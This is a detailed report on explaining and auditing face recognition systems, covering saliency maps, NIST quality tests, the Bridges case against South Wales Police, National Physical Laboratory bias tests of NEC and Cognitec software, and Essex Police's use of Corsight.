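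Explanations of face matches can mislead even when they use the network's internal values. Grad-CAM takes a coarse grid of these values and enlarges it to fit the photograph, assuming that each cell depends only on the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther showed that this assumption fails in deeper face recognition networks, where cells at the top of the grid drew information from the middle of the face. A map could then highlight the forehead because of something the network found around the nose. Even a correctly highlighted region is easy to misread. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* describes a matcher that compares small patches of two faces. When the head position differed between photographs, sometimes only 20% of the patches best matched the patch at the same place in the other photograph. A highlighted cheek therefore does not necessarily mean that the network compared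 it with the cheek in the other photograph.

A perfectly faithful map would still explain only one comparison. Lu and colleagues show two cases in which a network wrongly matched two different people, with maps that mark the nose and mouth. Those maps would look the same however often the network made such mistakes and whichever groups the mistakes affected most. Lu and colleagues also conclude that CorrRISE itself has no significant demographic bias because it gave sensible maps for eight varied pairs of faces, but eight pairs are far too few to support that conclusion.

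The XAIface project also built a tool that looks for patterns across many comparisons. In *XAIface*, Mirabet-Herranz, Winter and colleagues used a separate program to estimate sex and age in 3,000 matching and 3,000 non-matching pairs. Its sex estimates were correct about 81% of the time where face verification had succeeded and about 74% where it had failed, but its age estimates were slightly better where verification had failed. The researchers suggest that faces that are harder to verify may also be harder to classify by sex, though poor photographs could cause both problems. They present the project's heat maps as illustrations, without deletion or insertion scores.

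### The best case for match explanations

Match explanations are easiest to check when a researcher has created the difference that the map is supposed to find. In *Explainable Face Recognition*, Williford, May and Byrne (2020) did this with 561 photographs of 95 people. They used software to repaint one region of a face, such as the nose or eyebrows, so that a network might identify it as a different person. The rest of the face stayed the same, so any change in the network's output had to come from the repainted region.

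The explanation method received a photograph, a second photograph of the same person, and an altered version of the second. It had to mark the parts of the first photograph that matched the original second photograph better than the altered version. The researchers then replaced the marked pixels with those from an altered version of the first photograph, which the method had not received, and checked whether the network's identification changed.

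The best method for the researchers' largest network was DISE, an occlusion method that uses the network's internals to place its masks. When the researchers allowed DISE to wrongly mark 5% of the unaltered pixels, the pixels it marked changed the identification in 82% of cases. When they allowed 1%, this fell to 44%. DISE did best on eyebrows, with 98% at the 5% limit and 72% at the 1% limit.

These results are good evidence that a map can locate a real cause. However, the test worked only where that network could tell the altered face from the original, which left 543 of 3,648 cases. It also used differences in one region only, whereas two real people usually differ all over the face. A good score therefore supports the method in general, but an investigator with a map of a real match still has no known answer to check it against.

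Forensic examiners could use such a map as a lead. They compare the shape of the face, measure landmarks and look for scars, marks and blemishes, often starting from a list of candidates from face recognition software. Williford and colleagues found no evidence that the networks they studied used scars or moles. If the software in a case does not use scars, a matching scar is additional evidence. A map can also give an examiner a reason to doubt a candidate. In one search in the 2024 CorrRISE paper, the map attributed the similarity of the fourth and fifth candidates mainly to their glasses. An examiner can check for the glasses in the photographs and disregard them whether or not the map is right about the network.

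It is less clear that saliency maps would make examiners more accurate. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with these maps, found that other kinds of explanation usually worked better. In one medical experiment it covers, maps alone did not improve diagnosis, but maps with the AI's predictions and scores did. The review was not about face examiners. Phillips and Przybocki thought in 2020 that software could not yet write a report to forensic standards but might soon help an examiner write one.

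### Manipulated explanations

People can also make saliency maps misleading on purpose. Mirabet-Herranz and colleagues suggest that these maps may be one way to give people reasons for automated decisions, which European data protection law might require. Suppliers have also begun to offer explanations; Corsight, for example, has an explanation module. But a supplier defending a decision or seeking a certificate has a reason to prefer a reassuring explanation to an accurate one.

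Researchers have shown several ways to produce a false explanation. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) describes attacks on variants of LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that alter a model's input and record the effect on its output. The attacks made unfair models look fairer than they were. Other researchers distorted saliency maps by adjusting the model or changing the input image. Researchers have also shown that, when explaining a single decision, a dishonest developer can always construct a false explanation that hides the use of a discriminatory feature.

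Occlusion methods can be gamed because software can easily distinguish a photograph with black squares on it from an ordinary one. A dishonest developer could use one network for real searches and send the masked photographs to another that produces unobjectionable maps. Even an auditor who made the maps independently would get the wrong answer. Ordinary test photographs make this harder because they look more like the images in real use.

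*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that, under natural assumptions about an explanation method, there are data and models for which the method cannot distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. This theoretical result limits what an auditor can guarantee from such explanations, although they may still reveal problems in practice. Baniecki and Biecek's (2023) survey of attacks on explanations includes regulatory audits among the uses at risk.

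Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) applied these concerns to product assessment in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025). The paper accepts that explanation methods help researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models, but calls their secure and reliable use in assessment procedures "questionable". BSI wrote it partly for the experts working out how to put the EU AI Act into practice. A summary of the paper by the trade association Silicon Saxony, *BSI* (2025), mentions both disagreement between methods and manipulation. Pachl, Langer and colleagues also discuss the security weaknesses of explanation methods in *A View on Vulnerabilites*. Two of them work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a German testing and certification company.

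BSI's criticism concerns explanations calculated after a model has produced its output. It does not apply in the same way to a measurement of the photograph, which an assessor can check without knowing anything about the network.

### Named defects in a photograph

The standard ISO/IEC 29794-5 defines measurements of face image quality, including some that concern the camera and lighting and others that concern the person's pose or expression. Its reference implementation is Open Source Facial Image Quality (OFIQ), a free program commissioned by BSI. OFIQ locates the face and its landmarks, makes each measurement and converts it to a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning better quality. Because the code is public, anyone who doubts a score can run the program on the same photograph and trace how it calculated the score.

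| Component | How a tester can know the right answer | What a photographer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Head pose | Measure the angle of the head | Ask the person to face the camera |
| Distance between the eyes | Count the pixels, allowing for a turned head | Move closer or use a higher resolution |
| Exposure | Count very dark or very bright pixels | Adjust the light or the camera |
| Sharpness | Photograph the same scene in and out of focus | Refocus |
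| Covered face | Mark the hidden area by hand | Remove the obstruction |

NIST tests software that makes such measurements in its Specific Image Defect Detection track. Developers submit compiled libraries, as in the recognition tests, and NIST compares the libraries' outputs with known properties of the images. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* records that the first report, in September 2023, covered 20 measures and seven algorithms from five developers. Two months later, NIST revised the measures for open eyes, open mouths and covered faces to align them with the draft ISO standard.

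The known answers can be wrong. In March 2024, NIST corrected its results for one set of images because it had made a systematic error in measuring how far the heads tilted up or down. It could measure the angles again and recalculate every developer's score. Nobody could correct a saliency map of a real match this way, because there is no separate record of what the network relied on.

An operator can also test whether a defect report is correct. If the software reports that a traveller's photograph failed because the head was turned, a border officer can take another with the head straight and repeat the comparison. If the score hardly changes, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Nobody can retake a picture from old surveillance footage, but an analyst can photograph a volunteer from the same angle and check whether that lowers the score by a similar amount.

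NIST's defect detection test shows whether software measures the angle of a head correctly, not whether the angle caused a missed match. A second NIST test connects quality to recognition, but only for an overall score. NIST sets a threshold at which 15 accurate verification algorithms have an FNMR of 1% on airport pictures, discards the 1% of pictures that the quality software rates worst, and measures the FNMR again. It would fall to zero if the software had picked out exactly the pictures responsible. NIST reports that the rate does not always fall that far, because the software gives acceptable scores to some pictures that fail. The overall score also explains less than the separate measurements do. OFIQ calculates it with a neural network, and a photographer who sees a score of 40 does not know what to change.

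Even a perfect list of image defects would not explain the large differentials found in 2019, because false match rates also differed between groups in good photographs. The quality measurements may themselves be less accurate for some groups. For example, a program that counts dark pixels might classify dark skin as poor exposure and repeatedly prompt a traveller for a new picture. Since July 2024, NIST's reports have included an analysis of how quality measures vary between demographic groups.

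### NIST's principles and its tests

Phillips and Przybocki set out four principles for biometric systems that explain their decisions:

- **Explanation:** the system gives evidence or a reason for every decision. This principle alone does not require the reason to be correct.
- **Interpretable:** the people who use the explanation can understand it and do their work with it. A police officer in the street, a detective, a jury and a convicted person preparing an appeal need different amounts of detail.
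- **Explanation Accuracy:** the explanation correctly describes how the system reached its conclusion, even if the conclusion is wrong.
- **Knowledge Limits:** the system decides only under the conditions for which its developers designed and tested it, and flags other cases.

A heat map can easily satisfy the first principle and perhaps the second, but the third is much harder to satisfy. Phillips and Przybocki give the example of a system that identifies a car and explains that the object has four wheels and is the right size. The explanation is plausible, but it is false if the system relied on a resemblance to one car in its training images. They also observe that researchers had measured the accuracy of biometric decisions for more than 25 years without developing performance metrics for explanations. The test with repainted faces appeared the same year, and the deletion and insertion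 scores for face matches came later.

NIST did not turn the third principle into a test of match explanations. The eleven projects on its list of face evaluations include tests of verification, search, demographic effects, twins, altered photographs, age estimation and image quality, but none scores an explanation of why two faces matched. Defect detection comes closest to the fourth principle. Phillips and Przybocki illustrate that principle with an algorithm built for frontal faces, which should decline to compare two faces turned away from the camera. A reliable measurement of pose would let it do so.

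NIST could test occlusion methods without looking inside anyone's software, because these methods need only the similarity scores that the verification libraries already return. Repainted faces would provide test cases with known answers. To score the explanations that developers themselves provide, NIST would have to add a function to its interface and include the new test in the participation agreement.

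## The South Wales Police case and the British tests that followed

In August 2020, a British court ruled that a police force had not done enough to check whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had refused to disclose the makeup of its training data, so the court had to consider what a public body must do when it can't get internal evidence. British police and the Home Office, the interior ministry, have since used outcome tests to look for such bias.

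Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, brought the case against South Wales Police with support from the campaign group Liberty. The force had used NEC's NeoFace Watch software at about 50 public events since May 2017 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces, comparing them with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Bridges said he had been within range of the cameras twice, on Queen Street, a Cardiff shopping street, in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. The system produced ten alerts during the Queen Street deployment, two of them wrong.

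A lower court dismissed his claim in 2019. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds. Two concerned privacy and data protection, and the third was that the force had breached the public sector equality duty.

### A duty to find out

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. An earlier duty on race applied only to local authorities. Parliament replaced it with a broader one after the 1999 inquiry into the police investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, and later extended it to other characteristics such as sex. Drawing on earlier cases, the Court of Appeal said that an authority must consider equality before it adopts a policy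 and keep doing so afterwards. The authority cannot delegate the duty, and it must acquire any relevant information it lacks.

The duty concerns how an authority reaches a decision, so an authority that has properly investigated a policy's effects on different groups can still decide how much weight to give those effects. South Wales Police had carried out one equality assessment, in April 2017, and never followed it up.

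The lower court had seen no reason for the force to do more, because nobody had produced firm evidence that NeoFace Watch was biased. The Court of Appeal said this "put the cart before the horse", since the duty exists to stop an authority from overlooking such bias.

### The training data that NEC kept secret

Bridges relied on Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University. Jain explained that a system's accuracy depends considerably on its training data, and that too few faces from one group can produce high error rates for that group. South Wales Police appeared not to know what data NEC had used, so the force would have difficulty confirming whether the software was biased. Jain said that anyone checking for bias would need to know, at a minimum, how many men and women and how many people of different races the data contained.

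Paul Roberts, who ran the face recognition business at an NEC subsidiary, replied that the precise makeup, scale and sources of the training data were commercially sensitive. He said the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and covered a wide spectrum of ethnicities from different regions of the world, but he gave no figures for ethnicity. Jain answered that this was not enough to rule out bias, but acknowledged that he couldn't say whether the force's system discriminated, because he had not seen the data.

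Nobody outside NEC could check what Roberts said. Even a full count of the faces in the training set would not have shown whether the system made more mistakes with women, because a network trained on equal numbers of men and women can still do so. Jain was right that the force could not assess the training set without seeing it. But he overstated how much the force needed it, because NIST's 2019 study had measured differences in error rates between demographic groups without access to training data.

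The Court of Appeal declined to decide between the two witnesses because it considered doing so inappropriate in a judicial review. It noted that the force had obtained Roberts's statement only in response to the lawsuit. The judges wrote that NEC's secrecy might be understandable but did not enable the force to fulfil its own duty.

### The force's statistics and the human check

South Wales Police also offered a review by a constable, Dominic Edgell, of 290 alerts from about a year of use, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. White north Europeans accounted for 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones. Among women, 84 of 102 alerts were false (82%), compared with 124 of 188 among men (66%). Many of the false alerts for women matched them to two people on the watchlists who had unusually generic faces. Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias.

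The court found that he had used the wrong statistics, because he did not know who had walked past without triggering an alert. About 1.5% of the false alerts involved people who were not white north Europeans. If they made up 1.5% of passers-by, they triggered false alerts at the same rate as everybody else, but if they made up 0.5%, their rate was roughly three times as high. The force could not recover their share of passers-by because it immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not match, which protected those people's privacy. The court accepted the deletion, but said that the software might still have an inbuilt bias that needed testing.

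The lower court had also given weight to the fact that an officer looks at both pictures before anyone approaches the person, which it called a failsafe. The Court of Appeal gave three reasons why this did not satisfy the duty. First, the duty concerns how the force informs itself, and a later check on individual alerts does not supply the information it lacks. Second, people also make mistakes in identifying strangers, as English judges routinely warn juries. Third, Bridges's complaint was that the force had never obtained information about possible bias.

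### What the court decided

The court found that South Wales Police had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that NeoFace Watch had no unacceptable bias. It did not find that the software was biased, and Bridges had not alleged that it was. The duty required only reasonable steps to find out. The judges hoped that every force planning to use the technology would want to do everything reasonable to make sure that its software had no racial or gender bias.

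The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully but did not order NEC to disclose anything. Because the case concerned a police policy and not a prosecution, the court did not have to decide what a defendant may see.

Jain had wanted to know the makeup of the training data, but the judgment did not require any particular kind of evidence. A police force could therefore meet the duty without that information from NEC if someone independent measured the software's errors for each group.

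### Sending known people past the cameras

A year after the judgment, the Metropolitan Police won Home Office funding for such a test. The National Physical Laboratory ran it for that force and South Wales Police, and Mansfield reported the results in 2023. The laboratory recruited about 400 people (401 according to its later reports) from agencies that supply film extras and from the police cadets. In July and August 2022, the recruits walked past police cameras during five real deployments, four in central London and one on Queen Street in Cardiff.

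Staff scanned barcodes on the recruits' badges after each walk, so the laboratory knew how often members of each group had passed the cameras, including those who triggered no alert. Edgell had lacked these figures. The laboratory later replayed the video against its own watchlists and ignored every match to a member of the public, because it could not tell whether those matches were right.

The Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 custody photographs of some 116,000 people so that the recruits' faces could be compared with those of many strangers. The set had about 30,000 photographs of each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White). Its size made rare errors frequent enough to count, and the equal numbers ensured that no group had more false matches simply because the set contained more people like them. The laboratory also investigated six suspiciously high scores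 between a recruit and a supposed stranger, and removed four people from the set.

For live recognition, the laboratory counted how many recruits had at least one false match at each threshold:

| Threshold | FPIR, list of 178,000 | Asian recruits | Black recruits | White recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
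| 0.56 | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

Black recruits made 29% of the walks but were two thirds of the people falsely matched at a threshold of 0.56. Mansfield judged false positives equitable at thresholds of 0.60 (the software's default) and above, and recommended that police use a threshold in that range where they could.

Missed matches varied most clearly with age. At a threshold of 0.60, the system recognised recruits under 21 on 84% of their walks and those over 42 on 93%. Most of the youngest group were cadets who came on the most crowded day. On that day the system recognised people shorter than 170 centimetres 77% of the time and taller people 91% of the time, probably because others in the crowd hid the shorter people from the camera. The laboratory could suggest this explanation without looking inside the software because it had recorded height and crowd density as well as age.

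These results apply to the version of NeoFace that the two forces were using in 2022. NEC releases a new version roughly every year, so Bridges can't learn from these results whether the software used on Queen Street in 2017 was biased.

### The algorithm in the Police National Database

The laboratory reused its photographs to test other suppliers' software, including Corsight's. The most consequential results concerned a Cognitec algorithm that police across the UK use to search the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police run around 25,000 face searches on it a month. Most of the pictures police submit come from security cameras, phones, doorbells or social media.

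The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports 3,513 searches in which the 180,000 reference photographs included the right person. Without a threshold, Cognitec's algorithm ranked that person first in 3,510 searches, or 99.91%. It ranked the right person second in two others and could not process the remaining photograph.

They also ran 3,914 searches for recruits whose own photographs were not on the list, to measure false positives at each threshold.

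| Threshold | TPIR, all | FPIR, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

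An algorithm can rank the right person first almost every time and still produce false matches far more often for Black women than for White men. Suppose a photograph of a Black woman scores 0.95 against her own custody picture, which ranks first, and 0.82 against that of the most similar stranger. If her picture is not on the list, the stranger ranks first and passes a threshold of 0.80, producing a false match. For a White man, the corresponding scores might be 0.95 and 0.72. His picture also ranks first when it is on the list, but when it is absent, nobody passes the threshold. Ranking depends only on whether the right person scores higher than every stranger, so it does not show whether strangers score higher in one group than in another.

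The laboratory's 2023 assessment of NEC's software for retrospective searches has this weakness. Mansfield called the software equitable because it always ranked the right person first, whatever their demographic group. But his own figures for high scores between different people showed an imbalance much like the one in live recognition. Of the 17 recruits whose image scored at least 0.56 against someone else's, 11 were Black.

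Some of the Cognitec figures are less precise than they look. The 168 White recruits supplied roughly 1,640 searches, so their rate of 0.04% amounts to about one false positive. The measured rate for Black subjects, 5.5%, is well over a hundred times higher, but one more White false positive would have halved that ratio. For Black women, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, and even 5% is far above the White rate.

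These percentages also don't estimate how often real searches go wrong. The recruits' photographs were generally good, and the real database is about a hundred times larger. The larger size would increase false positives at a given threshold if the algorithm compares each image separately. The Home Office says the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was present, at the setting police used. In the laboratory's results, rates that high occur only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

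When a search returns the wrong person, the risk falls on that person, who may become a suspect because they resemble someone in a crime scene picture. The laboratory therefore also calculated who would be ranked first in wrong results. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, 37% of these candidates were Black women and 4% were White men. When it weighted the searches to match national arrest figures, the share of Black women fell to 9% and the share of White men rose to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the algorithm's own bias.

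The arrest-weighted figures still show a large imbalance. Asian people made up about 8% of the arrests but 31% of the wrong top candidates, and Black people made up about 10% of the arrests but 25% of those candidates. Part of this imbalance comes from the test database, in which only a third of the photographs showed White people. A database with the same ethnic mix as the arrests would probably return more White candidates.

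### When the laboratory calls a system equitable

In both studies, a system counted as equitable if it met any one of three criteria:

- Its error rates did not vary between groups, for example because there were no false positives at all.
- The variation was not statistically significant.
- The variation was inconsequential for the people affected in real use.

The laboratory calls a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A non-significant result can mean that the groups are alike or that the test was too small to detect a difference. Under the second criterion, the system counts as equitable in either case, so a biased system passes more easily when a laboratory recruits fewer people.

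This affected the results for NEC's system, which at threshold 0.60 recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and everybody else on 90%. Chance would produce such a gap 5.1% of the time, just over the limit, so Mansfield reported the system as equitable. With a somewhat larger group, the same gap would have failed the test. The false positives at that threshold raise a similar doubt. None of the six recruits with a false match was White, though White recruits made 45% of the walks. If each of the six had a 45% chance of being White, all six would belong to other groups only about 3% of the time. That comparison is weak evidence because the result itself suggested it, but it makes "equitable" look generous for a finding based on six people.

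Cognitec's results at threshold 0.85 would also pass. Black women had a false positive rate of 1.2% and White subjects had none, but the laboratory considered the differences too small to be statistically significant. At 0.90 there were no false positives in any group, so the system met the first criterion for false positives. However, it found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of White subjects and 87% of Black subjects, and these differences were significant.

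Running many comparisons creates the opposite problem, because each one has a chance of producing a false alarm. If k independent tests each have a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference,

chance of at least one false finding = 1 − 0.95^k

The Cognitec study reports twelve main comparisons. If these were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% limit would be 46%. A common correction divides the limit by the number of tests, which gives about 0.4% here. The laboratory did not make this correction in either study because a stricter limit makes it easier to miss a real difference.

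That was a reasonable choice for a test meant to detect bias. The laboratory classed differences that were not statistically significant as equitable, so a correction would have helped the suppliers. The main findings about Cognitec would have remained significant even with a correction, since chance would produce differences in false positives as large as those between ethnic groups, or between Black women and Black men, less than 0.1% of the time. The smaller overall difference between women and men would have lost its significance, because chance would produce one that large 2.5% of the time.

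The third criterion matters most to people a search could affect, but the laboratory did not say how large a difference has to be to count. A hundredfold difference may be harmless if the rates are one false alert in a million and one in a hundred million. A similar ratio is hard to dismiss when the rates are 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women, as they were at threshold 0.80. A regulator who adopted these criteria would need to set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require a test big enough to detect it.

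### The government's response and the inspection

The Home Office published the Cognitec results on 4 December 2025. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a page of parliamentary questions, ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024 and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. At 25,000 searches a month, police would have run about 350,000 between October 2024 and publication. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies throughout. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias until the previous week.

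The Home Office responded to the findings by pointing to a replacement algorithm from Idemia that, it said, police could use at settings with no significant demographic variation. It had chosen Idemia in an open competition and says the selection criteria included how well the bidders' algorithms performed in its own test environment. The National Physical Laboratory then tested the algorithm independently. The outcome tests gave the government a reason to replace Cognitec's algorithm and a way to compare possible replacements, though nobody had publicly explained why Cognitec's errors differed between groups.

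Until the replacement was ready, police relied on human review. They reissued training and guidance reminding officers that both a trained operator and an investigator must examine every possible match and look for other evidence. The Court of Appeal had rejected human review as an excuse for not investigating bias, but by 2025 the bias was known, and using officers to reduce its effects was more defensible. However, the laboratory had deliberately left human review out of its tests, so its results were not evidence for the Home Office's claim that these checks protected the public.

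The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used retrospective searches. In *Police*, a minister's answer to Parliament, Jones (2026) said the inspectors would look at whether any wrongful arrests had happened or were likely to have happened. By November 2026 the inspectorate had issued a warning. The Greek news site iGuRu.gr reported in *Αναγνώριση προσώπου στη Βρετανία* (2026) that officers did not always seem to have clear instructions on when a match was enough to act on. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, put the number of searches at issue at 291,341, about a year's use at the rate the Home Office had given.

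The Information Commissioner's Office also audited five police forces. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reported that the regulator made 107 recommendations and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The regulator's advice included checking that systems are accurate and reducing the risk of bias.

On 4 November 2026, the government announced plans for a new law on police use of biometrics. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. In 2020, it took a lawsuit by a member of the public to establish that South Wales Police had never checked its software for bias. A body with those powers could ask a force for its test results before the force deployed the cameras.

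## Essex Police: the evidence behind a purchase

Essex Police began regular use of live face recognition in August 2024, four years after the Court of Appeal ruled that a force must take reasonable steps to find out whether its software is biased. It uses software from the Israeli company Corsight, supplied through a contractor, Digital Barriers. Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings, who authorises the deployments, set out the force's evidence in a document dated February 2026. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, describes these main items:

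| Evidence | Date | Source | Available before regular use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match rates from NIST | 2022 | Supplier | Yes |
| Recognition rates from the US Department of Homeland Security | 2022 | Supplier | Yes |
| Acceptance tests | July 2024 | The force | Yes |
| Analysis of a false alert | October 2024 | The force and Corsight | No |
| Field study | February 2025 | University of Cambridge | No |
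| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | March 2025 | Supplier | No |
| Test on recorded street video | May 2025 | National Physical Laboratory | No |

During procurement, Essex Police asked the supplier for details of any independent bias tests. Jennings records no request for the makeup of the training data, information that Bridges's expert had considered essential. Jennings also notes that Britain had no agreed standard or mandatory test for live face recognition, so each force had to judge a supplier's evidence for itself.

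The Homeland Security test measured how often systems recognised volunteers in heavy foot traffic. Corsight's algorithm recognised 99.8% of them overall and more than 99.3% in every skin tone group. But a Big Brother Watch researcher pointed out in Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* that the test did not compare false positives between groups. The department also objected when Corsight advertised itself as "#1" based on the results, and said it did not know what the claim referred to.

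In the force's own acceptance tests, police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities walked past the cameras, and the system produced no false positives at a threshold of 45. A small test would probably have had that result anyway. The National Physical Laboratory later estimated one false alert in 8,300 passes at that threshold with a watchlist of 1,800, so a test with 500 passes would have a 94% chance of producing none. When the laboratory tested the system with a much longer watchlist, roughly 30 of the 48 false alerts at threshold 45 were for Black women, a pattern that a test with a few officers and a short watchlist could not have revealed.

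The force chose a threshold of 55 while it looked for further evidence. In an earlier version of its assessment, it had promised a threshold of 0.6 or above, a figure from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC's software. That test could not support any threshold for Corsight's software, whose scores are on a different scale. Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, told Computer Weekly that the earlier assessment was "clearly inadequate".

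### The supplier's bias figure

Corsight told the force that its algorithm had a "bias differential" of 0.0006, the lowest of any algorithm NIST had tested. The figure comes from the false match rates (FMRs) of four groups, at a threshold that gave white men a rate of 0.0010. The rate was 0.0007 for Black men, 0.0005 for white women and 0.0011 for Black women. Subtracting the lowest rate from the highest gives 0.0006, which Jennings describes as a difference of 6 in 10,000 comparisons. Dividing the highest by the lowest shows that the algorithm falsely matched Black women 2.2 times as often as white women.

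The difference is a poor measure of bias because it shrinks whenever both rates do. At a stricter threshold, the rates might be 0.000011 and 0.000005. The difference would then be a hundred times smaller, but the ratio would still be 2.2. An algorithm with rates of 0.0007 and 0.0001 would also have a difference of 0.0006, although one group's rate would be seven times the other's.

These rates also come from a threshold that no police force could use on the street. If a search of a 2,000-person watchlist amounts to 2,000 separate comparisons, an FMR of 0.0011 would produce false alerts for 89% of the unlisted Black women who walked by, compared with 63% of unlisted white women at their rate. The force needs to know how the groups compare at the much stricter threshold it uses, where the ratio may be different.

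Computer Weekly found nothing on NIST's website to support the figure of 0.0006 or the claim that the algorithm was the least biased. In NIST's table, Corsight's FMR for the highest group was 113 times its FMR for the lowest, which placed it 22nd. The best algorithm, from Idemia, had a ratio of 5. Corsight's four rates and NIST's ratio could both be correct, because NIST's table covers 50 groups and Corsight's rates cover only four. But rates for four groups, compared using a measure that doesn't show the ratio, aren't enough to support a claim that the algorithm is the least biased.

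SecurityInfoWatch's *Corsight AI facial recognition tech ranks top in NIST bias testing* reported in 2022 Corsight's public claim that its algorithm's FMRs for Black men and women were identical to those for white men and women. The four rates in Jennings's assessment contradict this claim. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported it alongside another NIST figure, which put the worst group's FMR at 20.63 times the geometric mean. When Computer Weekly asked about the discrepancies, Corsight called the article's facts "partial, manipulated and misleading" but did not specify which ones.

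NIST's figures are for one-to-one verification, while Essex Police searches a list. How far the figures apply to Essex's use depends on how Corsight's software searches, and the company did not answer the magazine's questions about that. Corsight had also not submitted a new algorithm to NIST since mid-2022.

The National Physical Laboratory later measured searches directly, using a version called Apollo 4. At a threshold of 40, the FPIR was 10.24% for Black women and 0.24% for White women, a ratio of about 43. The rate for White women probably comes from a single woman, so the ratio is imprecise, but even if that rate were five times higher, the ratio would still be much larger than 2.2.

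### A certificate for a management system

Biometric Update's headline, *Corsight first in facial recognition certified to ISO AI explainability standard*, is misleading about ISO/IEC 42001. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, which covers how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects faults. A certifier checks whether these arrangements meet the standard and whether the organisation follows them. The standard sets no maximum error rate for face recognition, so a company can be certified even if its algorithm is biased.

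The standard covers explainability, but a certifier can confirm that a company has a process for explaining its products without testing whether any particular explanation is true. The headline is especially misleading because Corsight also sells an explanation module, and a buyer could easily conclude that the certifier had checked whether the module's explanations are correct. In the same article, Matan Noga, Corsight's vice president of research and development, said the patented module gives "clear, detailed insights" into why two images match or do not, and recommended it for evidence in court. Noga gave no figures for how often those insights are correct.

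Jennings makes a similar mistake when he writes that Corsight's software achieved the certification, since the certificate applies to how the company manages AI. He also writes that the algorithm "passed" ISO/IEC 19795-1, but that standard describes how to test biometric systems and report the results, so a laboratory can follow it and still report that an algorithm performs badly. The evidence he lists includes a British Standards Institution audit against four further standards, one of which concerns medical images for 3D printing and has no obvious connection with recognising faces in a street.

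The certificate may still be useful to a buyer because it is some evidence that Corsight has a procedure for investigating faults that customers report. Essex Police had several faults to report.

### Why two studies found different recognition rates

The force commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to test the system in the street. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that 188 actors walked past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford during a real deployment. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* gives the recognition rate at the force's threshold. The other figures here come from Jennings and the National Physical Laboratory.

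| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People | 188 actors | 401 recruits |
| Video | Live in Chelmsford, February 2025 | Replayed from London and Cardiff, summer 2022 |
| TPIR at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Difference in TPIR, Black minus White | About 10 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |
| Was the difference significant? | Yes | No |

Several differences in design could help explain the gap of almost 40 percentage points in overall TPIR. Laboratory staff took the reference photographs on the day of the walks, with the recruits facing the camera in even light and without glasses. Police watchlists contain older, poorer pictures. If the Cambridge team used pictures like those, its recognition rate would have been lower for that reason alone.

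The video was different too. The laboratory recorded on bright summer days, whereas the Cambridge actors walked past Essex Police's own cameras in February. The force's system then ignored any face smaller than 50 pixels in the live image, so it would have missed anyone who stayed too far away. The laboratory had also asked its recruits to walk through the zone the cameras covered and not to look down at their phones. Even under those conditions, the TPIR it measured ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% in Piccadilly Circus.

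The software versions may also have differed, since Jennings does not give the version that Cambridge tested. Watchlist length is a less likely cause, because the laboratory expects it to have little effect on TPIR.

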